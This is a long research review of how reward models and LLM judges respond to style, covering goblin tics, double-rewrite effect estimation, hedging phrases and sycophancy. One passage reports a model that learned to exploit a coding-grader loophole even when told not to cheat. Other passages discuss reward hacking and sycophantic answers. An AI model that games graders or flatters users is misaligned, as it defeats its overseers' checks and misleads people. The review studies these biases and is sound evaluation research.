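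OpenAI also describes how the habit could grow. Some of the playful answers that earn high rewards mention goblins, so the model writes more answers that do. Developers then reuse the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and the next model learns the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did after losing that setting.

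OpenAI says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents this feedback loop as the established cause. To confirm the loop, OpenAI would have to train a model without those examples and count the tics again.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how such a habit spreads in small open models. They generated goblin-filled answers to ordinary requests and trained models to imitate those answers under various system prompts. In one experiment, they trained models with no system prompt, with a specific prompt, or with first one and then the other. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific prompts.

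| Training | Rate under the specific prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a specific prompt barely spread the habit of mentioning goblins to other prompts. This held for the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, under which the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. But when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the two models tested mentioned goblins in 39% and 51% of answers under other prompts.

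Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays unless asked to play another role. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to this default changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a more distant one has a local effect. They measured distance by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no prompt. Across four trained behaviours, including goblin mentions, the behaviour spread less when the distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

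These results suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning data may have done more to spread the goblins than the Nerdy reward did directly. They aren't conclusive, because training a model to imitate answers that all contain a goblin is very different from reinforcement learning with a slight preference for goblins. In another reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave a model coding problems with a loophole in the grading, under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This shows that reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour without later fine-tuning, though the behaviour here was cheating rather than a verbal tic.

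### The fixes

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For future models, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the root cause in later models, but the Codex instruction does not, and PC Gamer fairly calls it a band-aid.

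A filter or a count based on words alone will also catch legitimate uses. When OpenAI checked its list of odd creatures, most uses of "frog" turned out to be appropriate, as they would be in an answer about amphibians. Wu and colleagues propose reporting two rates for this reason:

incidence = responses containing the word / all responses

unwarranted incidence = responses in which at least one use of the word is unnecessary or inappropriate / all responses

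Suppose "frog" and "goblin" each appear in 20 of 1,000 responses, and human readers judge 2 of the uses of "frog" and 18 of the uses of "goblin" to be out of place. Both words have an incidence of 2%, but the unwarranted incidence is 0.2% for "frog" and 1.8% for "goblin". OpenAI's published increases count every mention, so legitimate uses may account for some of the growth, though probably not much of a 40-fold increase. The unwarranted incidence depends on the readers' judgment, and Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how often readers agree.

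Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine a habit to one setting without filtering words. While training a model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they added a penalty for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the other. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, it rose slightly in both. A developer could use this method to offer a playful setting without making the others playful, though for goblins they have shown this only in small models trained by imitation.

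It isn't clear how well OpenAI's fixes worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed the company's documentation up to October 1, 2026, and describe a September note on the writing of two GPT-6 models. The note uses side-by-side examples to illustrate stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but gives no overall rate for verbal tics.

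## Rewriting a response twice to measure what a reward model rewards

Replacing "goblin" with "fault" changes one word, but warmth or humility can run through a whole answer, so removing it means rewriting the answer. Researchers who need thousands of rewrites usually get them from a language model, which tends to change other things too, even when instructed not to. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for this. After the model has removed an attribute, it rewrites its own text to put the attribute back. The researcher then compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

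### The effect of an attribute

Suppose we want to know how much a reward model rewards warmth. For every answer in a dataset, imagine a twin that differs only in whether it is warm. The effect of warmth on that answer is the warm version's reward minus the plain version's. Averaging over different sets of answers gives three quantities, whose names come from the statistics of medical trials:

ATE (average treatment effect) = average of (reward with the attribute − reward without it), over all answers

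ATT (effect on the treated) = the same average, over answers that have the attribute

ATU (effect on the untreated) = the same average, over answers that lack it

The ATT and ATU can be very different. Warm answers in a dataset may mostly be replies to people in distress, where removing the warmth would lower the reward by 0.8 points. Plain answers may mostly be about spreadsheets, where adding warmth would raise the reward by 0.1. If 30% of the answers are warm, the ATE is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, which describes neither group well. The ATU is the relevant number for a developer who worries that training will make a plain model effusive.

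The naive way to estimate these effects is to compare different answers:

naive estimate = mean reward of answers with the attribute − mean reward of answers without it

Confounders distort this estimate. If the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typing errors, the estimated effect of sentiment will include the effect of those errors.

Rewriting avoids that comparison. The original answer is y, and its rewrite with the attribute reversed is y′. Rewriting y′ to restore the attribute to its original state gives y″. R is the reward. The table shows what each method calculates for a single answer.

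| Method | Answer has the attribute | Answer lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(y′) | R(y′) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(y″) − R(y′) | R(y′) − R(y″) |

The average of the middle column estimates the ATT, and the average of the right-hand column estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

In one example from the paper, a review full of typing errors scores −7.6. Its rewrite, y′, scores −5.6, and so does y″, the rewrite of y′. The review has the attribute being tested, so the single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The attribute seems to lower the score by two points, but it has no effect. The score rose because GPT-4o corrected the typing errors while rewriting, as it nearly always did whatever attribute it was changing. Both y′ and y″ contain the corrections, so the double-rewrite estimate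 is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and other features ξ that it may change (such as grammar).

The first assumption is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting. A model that removes warmth must be as likely to fix a typing error as one that adds it. The second is that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the rest of the response:

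R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ)

For an answer that has the attribute, the average double-rewrite difference is then:

average of R(y″) − R(y′) = f(1, Z) + average g(ξ″) − f(0, Z) − average g(ξ′) = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)

The two g terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, which leaves the effect of W with everything else the same. Individual rewrites can still be off in either direction, so the result holds only for the average over many answers.

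The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to end up with the same distribution of off-target features as the first, even though it starts from text the model has already polished. If the second pass adds another 0.2 points of polish, the ATT will be 0.2 too high and the ATU 0.2 too low. These errors cancel in the ATE only if half the answers have the attribute. Many analysts are interested in only the ATT or only the ATU, and their estimates contain the full error.

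### Trait language that breaks the assumptions

Rewriting twice does not remove the effect of length when a warm reply needs more words than a neutral one. Suppose a rewriter removes the warmth from a 60-word reply to a worried patient by cutting it to 40 words, then adds 20 words to make it warm again. The reward model gives no points for warmth but 0.02 points per word. The double-rewrite estimate for warmth is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, the same as the single-rewrite estimate, because the warm version is 20 words longer in both comparisons. This length difference violates the first assumption, and further rewriting would not help. The estimate is correct if we count the extra words as part of being warm, which makes length a mediator. But it is 0.4 too high as an estimate of the effect of tone alone, which is zero here.

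In a more serious case from the RATE paper's samples, changing the tone also changed a factual claim. When GPT-4o rewrote a positive answer to make it negative, it changed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the claim. Double rewriting counts the difference between the two rewrites, 0.070, as an effect of sentiment, but the reward model may have been penalising a false statement.

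Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects systematically in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They gave language models 2,048 rewriting requests and scored the results with fixed formulas for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, the models also made it more formal. The models had more trouble making a text harder but less formal than changing both in the same direction. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median distance from the requested result was 0.535 for opposing changes and 0.404 for matching ones, on scales where each feature runs from 0 to 1.

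If a model makes text more formal when making it more complex, and less formal when simplifying it, the changes in formality won't cancel. RATE's complexity rewrites seem vulnerable to this. In one of them, "a fun and exciting way to spend your free time" became a "dynamic and exhilarating avenue to occupy your leisure time", which is both more complex and more formal. Telling the model to change nothing else, as RATE does, probably isn't enough. Chang and colleagues tried a similar instruction, along with more detailed prompts, and the side effects remained severe. Generating many rewrites and keeping the closest one reduced the side effects slowly, with gains continuing up to 128 attempts per request.

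The second assumption fails when the reward for a trait depends on something the rewriter alters. Answer A in the sand example says "I may be wrong" and gives 600 kilograms. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for the doubt when the figure is wrong and subtracts 0.5 when the figure is right. GPT-4o corrects the figure to 1,600 kilograms in the first rewrite, and the correction remains in the second. The off-target change is the same in both directions, so the first assumption holds. But both rewrites have the right figure, so double rewriting gives an estimate of −0.5 for an answer where the true effect is +0.3. A reward model that rewarded doubt only where it was justified, as we might want, would be especially hard to measure this way.

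Some rewrites also remove information that a second rewrite can't recover. One sample answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, it requested more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate is therefore −0.007, which would mean that helpfulness slightly lowered the reward. The single-rewrite estimate, 0.117, is surely nearer the truth here. GPT-4o never saw the user's question, which must have made the second rewrite harder, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the question could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

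A test of humility could fail in a similar way. If the first rewrite removes "this figure varies with moisture" as a sign of doubt, the second may add back only a generic "I may be wrong". The comparison would then measure the effect of that phrase but not of the useful warning.

### Tests with known answers

To check the estimates, Reber and colleagues built datasets in which they knew, or could reasonably assume, the true effect. One test used film reviews to measure whether starting with a vowel raised the reward. It should have no effect, but the reviews that started with vowels also had typing errors, such as "aer" for "are". GPT-4o corrected these errors when rewriting the reviews, so a single rewrite made starting with a vowel seem to lower the reward.

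The samples they print include three reviews of this kind, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The average effect across them is −0.021 with single rewriting and 0.0001 with double rewriting. But in two of them the first rewrite still starts with a vowel. In one, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes". Double rewriting would have given almost zero for those two even if initial vowels had affected ArmoRM's scores. Only the third, which went from "Imagine" to "Picture" and back, is a fair test. Its single-rewrite effect is −0.032 and its double-rewrite effect is −0.001. Anyone using the method should therefore count how often the rewriter changes the target attribute, because failures pull the estimate towards zero.

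Another test used a sentiment classifier, a small model that scores how positive a text is, in place of a reward model. Making a review longer shouldn't make it more positive, so the true effect of length should be close to zero. The researchers started with 2,287 reviews in each of four groups: long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative. They then changed the mixture in steps until every long review was positive and every short one was negative. The naive estimate of length's effect grew as length and sentiment became more correlated, and by the end it included the whole effect of sentiment. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

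In a third test, the researchers made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well. They didn't know the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it shouldn't depend on the mixture of answers. The naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with the double rewrite varying less. This is good evidence against the naive method but weaker evidence for the second rewrite, since a constant estimate can still be wrong.

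The vowel test shows most directly why the second rewrite matters. It also suits the method well, because GPT-4o fixes typing errors in both directions, so the first assumption holds almost by construction. None of these tests includes an off-target change that depends on the direction of rewriting, such as losing words along with warmth.

### How much reward models favour length

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading open reward models. The naive estimates were larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. FsfairX was biased towards length, but less than the naive estimate indicated. OffsetBias, which was designed to correct FsfairX's biases, no longer had the length bias but had a new penalty for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and didn't penalise complexity.

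Using one rewrite instead of two also changes the measured effect of length, and the difference is drastic on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The paper prints ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers, four long and four short, which are enough to show where the difference comes from. The table gives the average effect of length in those samples.

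| Answers | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Four long answers (ATT) | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Four short answers (ATU) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| All eight (ATE) | 0.019 | 0.002 |

One of the short answers, an informal post about shooting games with sentences that began in lower case, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.147. Most of the gain evidently came from the more polished writing rather than the length. The table may understate the effect of length, because GPT-4o was told only to make the text "shorter", and the final version may be longer than the original post. Eight answers are also far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias.

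These results illustrate how AlpacaEval's regression and Huang and colleagues' length correction can also remove credit for good writing. Fein and colleagues still found length bias in their five reward models, so these results don't show that it is mostly an artefact. They also found that reward models can score the style of particular language models more highly, which is a good reason to rewrite twice. A single rewrite compares a human's or another model's writing with GPT-4o's, so a bias towards GPT-4o's style would distort the result. With two rewrites, both texts are in GPT-4o's style.

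A more recent study of judge models also shows that a correlation with style need not reflect an effect of style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that length and style were the strongest observable predictors of the size of the gap between two Gemma judges' scores for the same texts. But when the researchers compressed 24 of the texts to about 70% of their length, the gap changed by only 0.02 standard deviations. Removing hedging and emphasis changed it by 0.04. The margins of error exclude effects larger than about 0.2, so neither length nor hedging was the main reason the judges disagreed about these texts. The study used single rewrites, so an off-target change could have hidden an effect, though it would have had to offset both edits almost exactly.

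### Cost and limits

Double rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 at 2024 GPT-4o prices to produce both sets of rewrites for 25,000 film reviews, or about a quarter of a cent per review. Writing the instructions takes most of the work. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers added an instruction not to. It also tended to avoid making text less helpful, probably because of its safety training.

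Some attributes don't apply to every text. Neutral questions have no clear sentiment, and GPT-4o changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size" in a question about folding clothes. The researchers read samples to find such cases and kept only datasets where the attribute made sense. They concede that there is no objective standard for a good counterfactual, so judging whether the rewrites are good enough is subjective. They also note that we can't infer how a language model trained on a reward model will behave from that reward model's sensitivity to an attribute.

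An automatic check on the rewrites may be unreliable for hedging. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four judge models whether the meaning was the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding text. In one case it identified the change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. A checklist that told the judges to look for changes in certainty and frequency reduced DeepSeek's errors to 1 in 78, although another judge, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80.

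The rewriter in Kaliutau's study had instructions to keep every fact and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found possible further changes of meaning in 20. In a study of humility, such changes would mix the effect of a claim's substance into the measured effect of its wording.

### Later uses and alternatives

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied double rewriting to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add each feature to 100 plain answers and then remove it. They compared how often four reward models and three judge models preferred the version with the feature, and asked people to choose between the same pairs. The human choices are useful because they give a standard for how much a feature should count. The study corresponds to the ATU because it starts only from answers without the feature.

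People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models preferred it at a similar rate, but the judge models preferred it about 75–85% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A high disagreement rate can reflect noise as well as a bias towards the feature, because two judges who each picked at random would disagree half the time. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, even though both chose the sycophantic version at similar rates.

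The jargon results also show why natural data can mislead us about people's preferences. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, jargon was less favourably associated with human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated. The answers with jargon in the training data may also have been better in other ways.

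Results for vagueness are harder to interpret. To make an answer vague, GPT-4o replaced specific claims about fat, inflammation and diabetes with general statements that exercise helps. The second rewrite then had to add specific claims back, possibly different ones. A preference between these versions is partly about substance, so calling it a style bias would be misleading.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RewardExplainer* that methods like RATE need a list of attributes in advance, and that broad attributes can miss what a reward model responds to. OpenAI's audit, for example, would have missed goblins if it had tested only playfulness. They instead train a language model to compare two answers and propose specific behaviours that might explain the difference in reward. They then test each proposal with two rewrites. If the proposal is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring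 answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's reward.

Requiring that adding a behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward partly protects against the typing-error problem. If rewriting always improves an answer, a useless behaviour may appear to help when added, but removing it will also raise the reward, so the proposal will fail. A proposal about warmth could still pass both tests if the rewriter also shortens text when removing warmth. On FsfairX, one of the reward models in the RATE study, fewer than half of the best trained model's proposals passed both tests (48.4%, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's).

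Other researchers accept the errors of a single rewrite. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on such rewrites, calling them imperfect but still useful. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use them to correct panels of judge models. They change the formatting or wordiness of some inputs, record how the judges' scores shift together, and give less weight to the patterns of scoring that shift most. Instead of cancelling the error from bad rewrites, they prove a limit on it:

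error in the correction ≤ 2 × (systematic error + sampling error) / size of the largest style effect

A single rewrite is therefore good enough for removing a bias if the rewrite's flaws are small compared with that bias. In the typing-error example the flaws are too large, because a judge that rightly rewarded the corrected spelling would appear to have a style bias. On Chatbot Arena data, the corrected panel matched human votes 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best existing method. As with AlpacaEval, closer agreement with Arena votes doesn't show that the panel judges substance better.

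## Inserting and removing trait phrases, then scoring again

A researcher can test whether a judge rewards a phrase such as "I may be wrong" by inserting or deleting it and scoring the answer again. To test whether the judge rewards the phrase more than the behaviour it is meant to signal, the researcher has to vary both.

In the sand example, humble conduct means telling the user which figure to doubt and how to check it. We can write four versions of the answer, all with the correct figure of 1,600 kilograms. Two contain "I may be wrong about this", and one of those two, plus one of the others, contains the advice to weigh a bucket of sand. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of ten:

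| | No humble phrases | Humble phrases |
|---|---|---|
| No humble conduct | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Humble conduct | 5.6 | 6.6 |

effect of phrases = [(6.2 − 5.0) + (6.6 − 5.6)] / 2 = 1.1

effect of conduct = [(5.6 − 5.0) + (6.6 − 6.2)] / 2 = 0.5

interaction = (6.6 − 5.6) − (6.2 − 5.0) = −0.2

This judge gives humble phrases more than twice as much credit as humble conduct, so a model trained on its scores could gain more from adding a stock sentence than from giving useful advice. The interaction measures how much conduct changes the value of the phrases. Here, the phrases add slightly less to the score when the advice is also present. If the judge rewarded the phrases only when the answer's conduct matched them, the interaction would be large and positive.

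The phrases and the advice both add words, so the researcher should pad all four versions to the same length with neutral filler, such as a remark that many people use trailers for garden work. The filler also serves as a control. If it alone raises the first score from 5.0 to 5.3, then 0.3 of the 1.2 points for the humble phrase came from adding a sentence. Readers unaware of the test's purpose should confirm that the phrase left the figure and the advice unchanged.

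The test also needs several judges and many answers, because one judge can score the same text differently each time. In *Style over Substance?*, six models reviewed ten papers ten times each. Four of the models typically varied by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale when scoring the same paper, but Gemini 3.5 Flash varied by 1.24.

### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues had 100 questions for each of the five features in their double-rewriting study. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions, which call for specific answers. From the models' and people's choices between the rewritten versions, the study calculated two rates:

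skew = pairs where the model prefers the version with the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model and the human majority disagree / all pairs

The target for skew is the rate at which people prefer the feature, which need not be 50%. These are the results for the four reward models:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
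| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 45% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

(The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%.)

The jargon result is worse than the skew suggests. If the reward models' choices were independent of people's, the two would disagree on about 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so there is no sign that the reward models preferred jargon more often where people did.

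Human judgments are a shaky standard for the length and sycophancy pairs because the judges often disagreed. Three people judged each pair, and the study's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 66.7%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, which means only about 16% and 22% of the votes were unanimous, compared with 57% for vagueness. However, the three researchers who judged the vagueness pairs also wrote the study, and they had chosen questions where vagueness would be a flaw.

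Some pairs also differ in more than the intended feature. In the printed example for length, the longer version replaces "improves cardiovascular health" with a claim that people "may experience" better heart function and adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, so it contains more hedging and more information. The printed prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the second rewrite may have kept its lists.

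### How little data creates a bias

To find where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having a feature and being preferred averaged 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models may have exaggerated weak patterns in their data, but establishing this would require comparing them with a model trained on different data.

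Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested directly whether biased training data makes reward models favour certain formats. They started with a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which either answer contained a format they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one didn't. The table shows how often reward models trained on this data preferred test answers with the format.

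| Biased data added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding only about 100 pairs, or 0.14%, moved the preference for lists by 20 points. But the filter had removed every example in which an answer with a list lost, so the data had no counterexamples to those pairs. In ordinary data, with many lists on both sides, they would probably matter less. The result is more worrying for rare wording. If "I may be wrong" appears in very few pairs and nearly always loses, a reward model could learn from those few to penalize it heavily.

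Selection and training then amplified the bias. When Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards both formats to pick the best of many answers, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew. Repeated training, in which the model writes new answers and trains on the reward model's labels for them, had a stronger effect. One round with about 20,000 prompts produced roughly as much bias as a single training run on three times as many prompts.

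The study also tested affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are…", which are close to trait language. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with these openings 88.75% of the time, but ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, preferred them only 28.5% of the time.

### Repair with counterfactual pairs

If a few pairs can create a bias, a few might also remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and told GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature, teaching them to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

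| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The altered pairs always train the reward model against the feature, which is a mistake for structure because the reward models already favoured it about as often as people did. A better method would train the model to favour each feature as often as people do.

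Another weakness of the altered pairs is that GPT-4o edited only the rejected answer, which was already worse. A reward model could therefore learn to penalize GPT-4o's editing instead of the jargon. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each test pair. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer deals with this problem during training by reserving one internal dimension for changes common to different kinds of rewrite and leaving that dimension out of its corrections.

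*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct a reward for one bias, training can shift to exploiting another. The paper notes that models may write longer answers when uncertain because they add qualifications. A penalty on length could therefore teach a model to omit those qualifications. Repairing several biases together may help. When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, close to the results of the separate repairs.

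### Phrases of confidence and doubt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found early evidence, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, that an assertive manner affects how people judge facts. They told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then had crowd workers mark factual errors. They also checked a subset themselves as the expert standard. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

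| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Experts found the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowd workers found the fewest. This doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the instructions also changed what the models wrote. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But a difference in content doesn't easily explain why crowd workers missed so many more of the errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell which caused the other.

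*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) inserted phrases into existing answers while keeping the content fixed. Its benchmark, EMBER, has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in plain, confident and doubtful versions. The judge also receives a reference answer, so it can check correctness without relying on the added phrase. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in the plain version, 91.2% with confidence added and 73.7% with doubt added. For Llama-3-8B, doubt reduced acceptance from 95.0% to 47.8%. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised acceptance slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

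EMBER has no neutral filler, and some of its insertions are awkward, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". This may be why even confident phrases usually lowered scores a little. But awkwardness would affect both kinds of phrase, so it probably can't explain why doubtful phrases lowered GPT-4o's verdicts by 19 points and confident ones by only 1.5.

The benchmark also counts how often a phrase changes the verdict:

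verdict switch rate = share changed from correct to incorrect + share changed from incorrect to correct

Comparing verdicts one by one can reveal instability that overall accuracy misses. In a second test, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B switched 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy changed by only 1.9 points because switches from right to wrong nearly cancelled out those from wrong to right.

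A judge that ignored doubt altogether would pass EMBER, but Fein and colleagues set a more demanding standard for reward models that can answer the question:

correct ≥ correct with doubt ≥ wrong with doubt ≥ wrong

This is a two-by-two design with correctness in place of humble conduct, and it shows why the average effect of a phrase can mislead. Suppose a phrase expressing doubt lowers the score of a correct answer by 0.5 and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.5. The average effect is zero, but the interaction of −1.0 shows that the reward model is responding to the phrase as it should.

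Fein and colleagues' five reward models penalised doubt in wrong answers as well as right ones. To correct this, the researchers compared the models' internal activity on doubtful and plain versions of the same answers, then removed the average difference before the models computed a score. After this change, each model scored the plain version higher when it had ranked the answers correctly and the doubtful version higher when it had not. The change didn't lower average accuracy on a general test.

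More recent judges still penalise hedging, at least in scientific writing. For *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions, once in a confident style and once in a hedged one. All six reviewer models favoured the confident versions. The table gives results for three of them, as percentages of papers.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
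|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

The preference appeared among both accepted and rejected papers, except for Gemini on the rejected ones. It came more from a penalty for hedging than from a reward for confidence. All six models scored the hedged versions, which had 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, below the originals. Only two scored the confident versions above the originals. In a separate test with the three reviewers in the table, inserting hedges into the confident papers lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing emphatic words clearly affected only Claude's.

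Hedges can also weaken a claim. In one sample, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. The new wording no longer claims that the method succeeds, so a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. An automatic test of factual consistency gave the hedged papers 0.895, the lowest score of any version. The score rose to 0.935 when the researchers deleted the hedges and emphatic words before testing, but a test run without those words can't show whether they had changed the meaning.

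### Praise and agreement

Flattery raises a similar problem. To produce the sycophantic versions, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language. For the question about modern art, GPT-4o could do this by praising the question or by agreeing that modern art is lazy. Praise is trait language, but agreement changes what the answer asserts, and either could explain why the judge models strongly preferred these versions.

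If warmer models also agree with users more, ordinary outputs won't separate warmth from agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after warmth training, with and without a false belief in the user's question, and found that the warm versions were more sycophantic. Researchers therefore have to vary tone and agreement independently. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) did this with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and either moved towards the user's position or stayed balanced. The complimentary but balanced version could call a worry about self-driving cars "very thoughtful" without adopting the user's view of them.

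A related experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) varied sycophancy and human-like style independently. In the less human-like style, sycophancy raised the rated quality of a response by 0.62 points and people's willingness to return by 0.76. The interaction for willingness to return was −0.55, so sycophancy added only about 0.2 in the human-like style. (This assumes the regression codes each factor as 0 or 1, which fits its standard errors.) The two seem to be partial substitutes, so a test that varied only one would measure a different effect depending on the level of the other.

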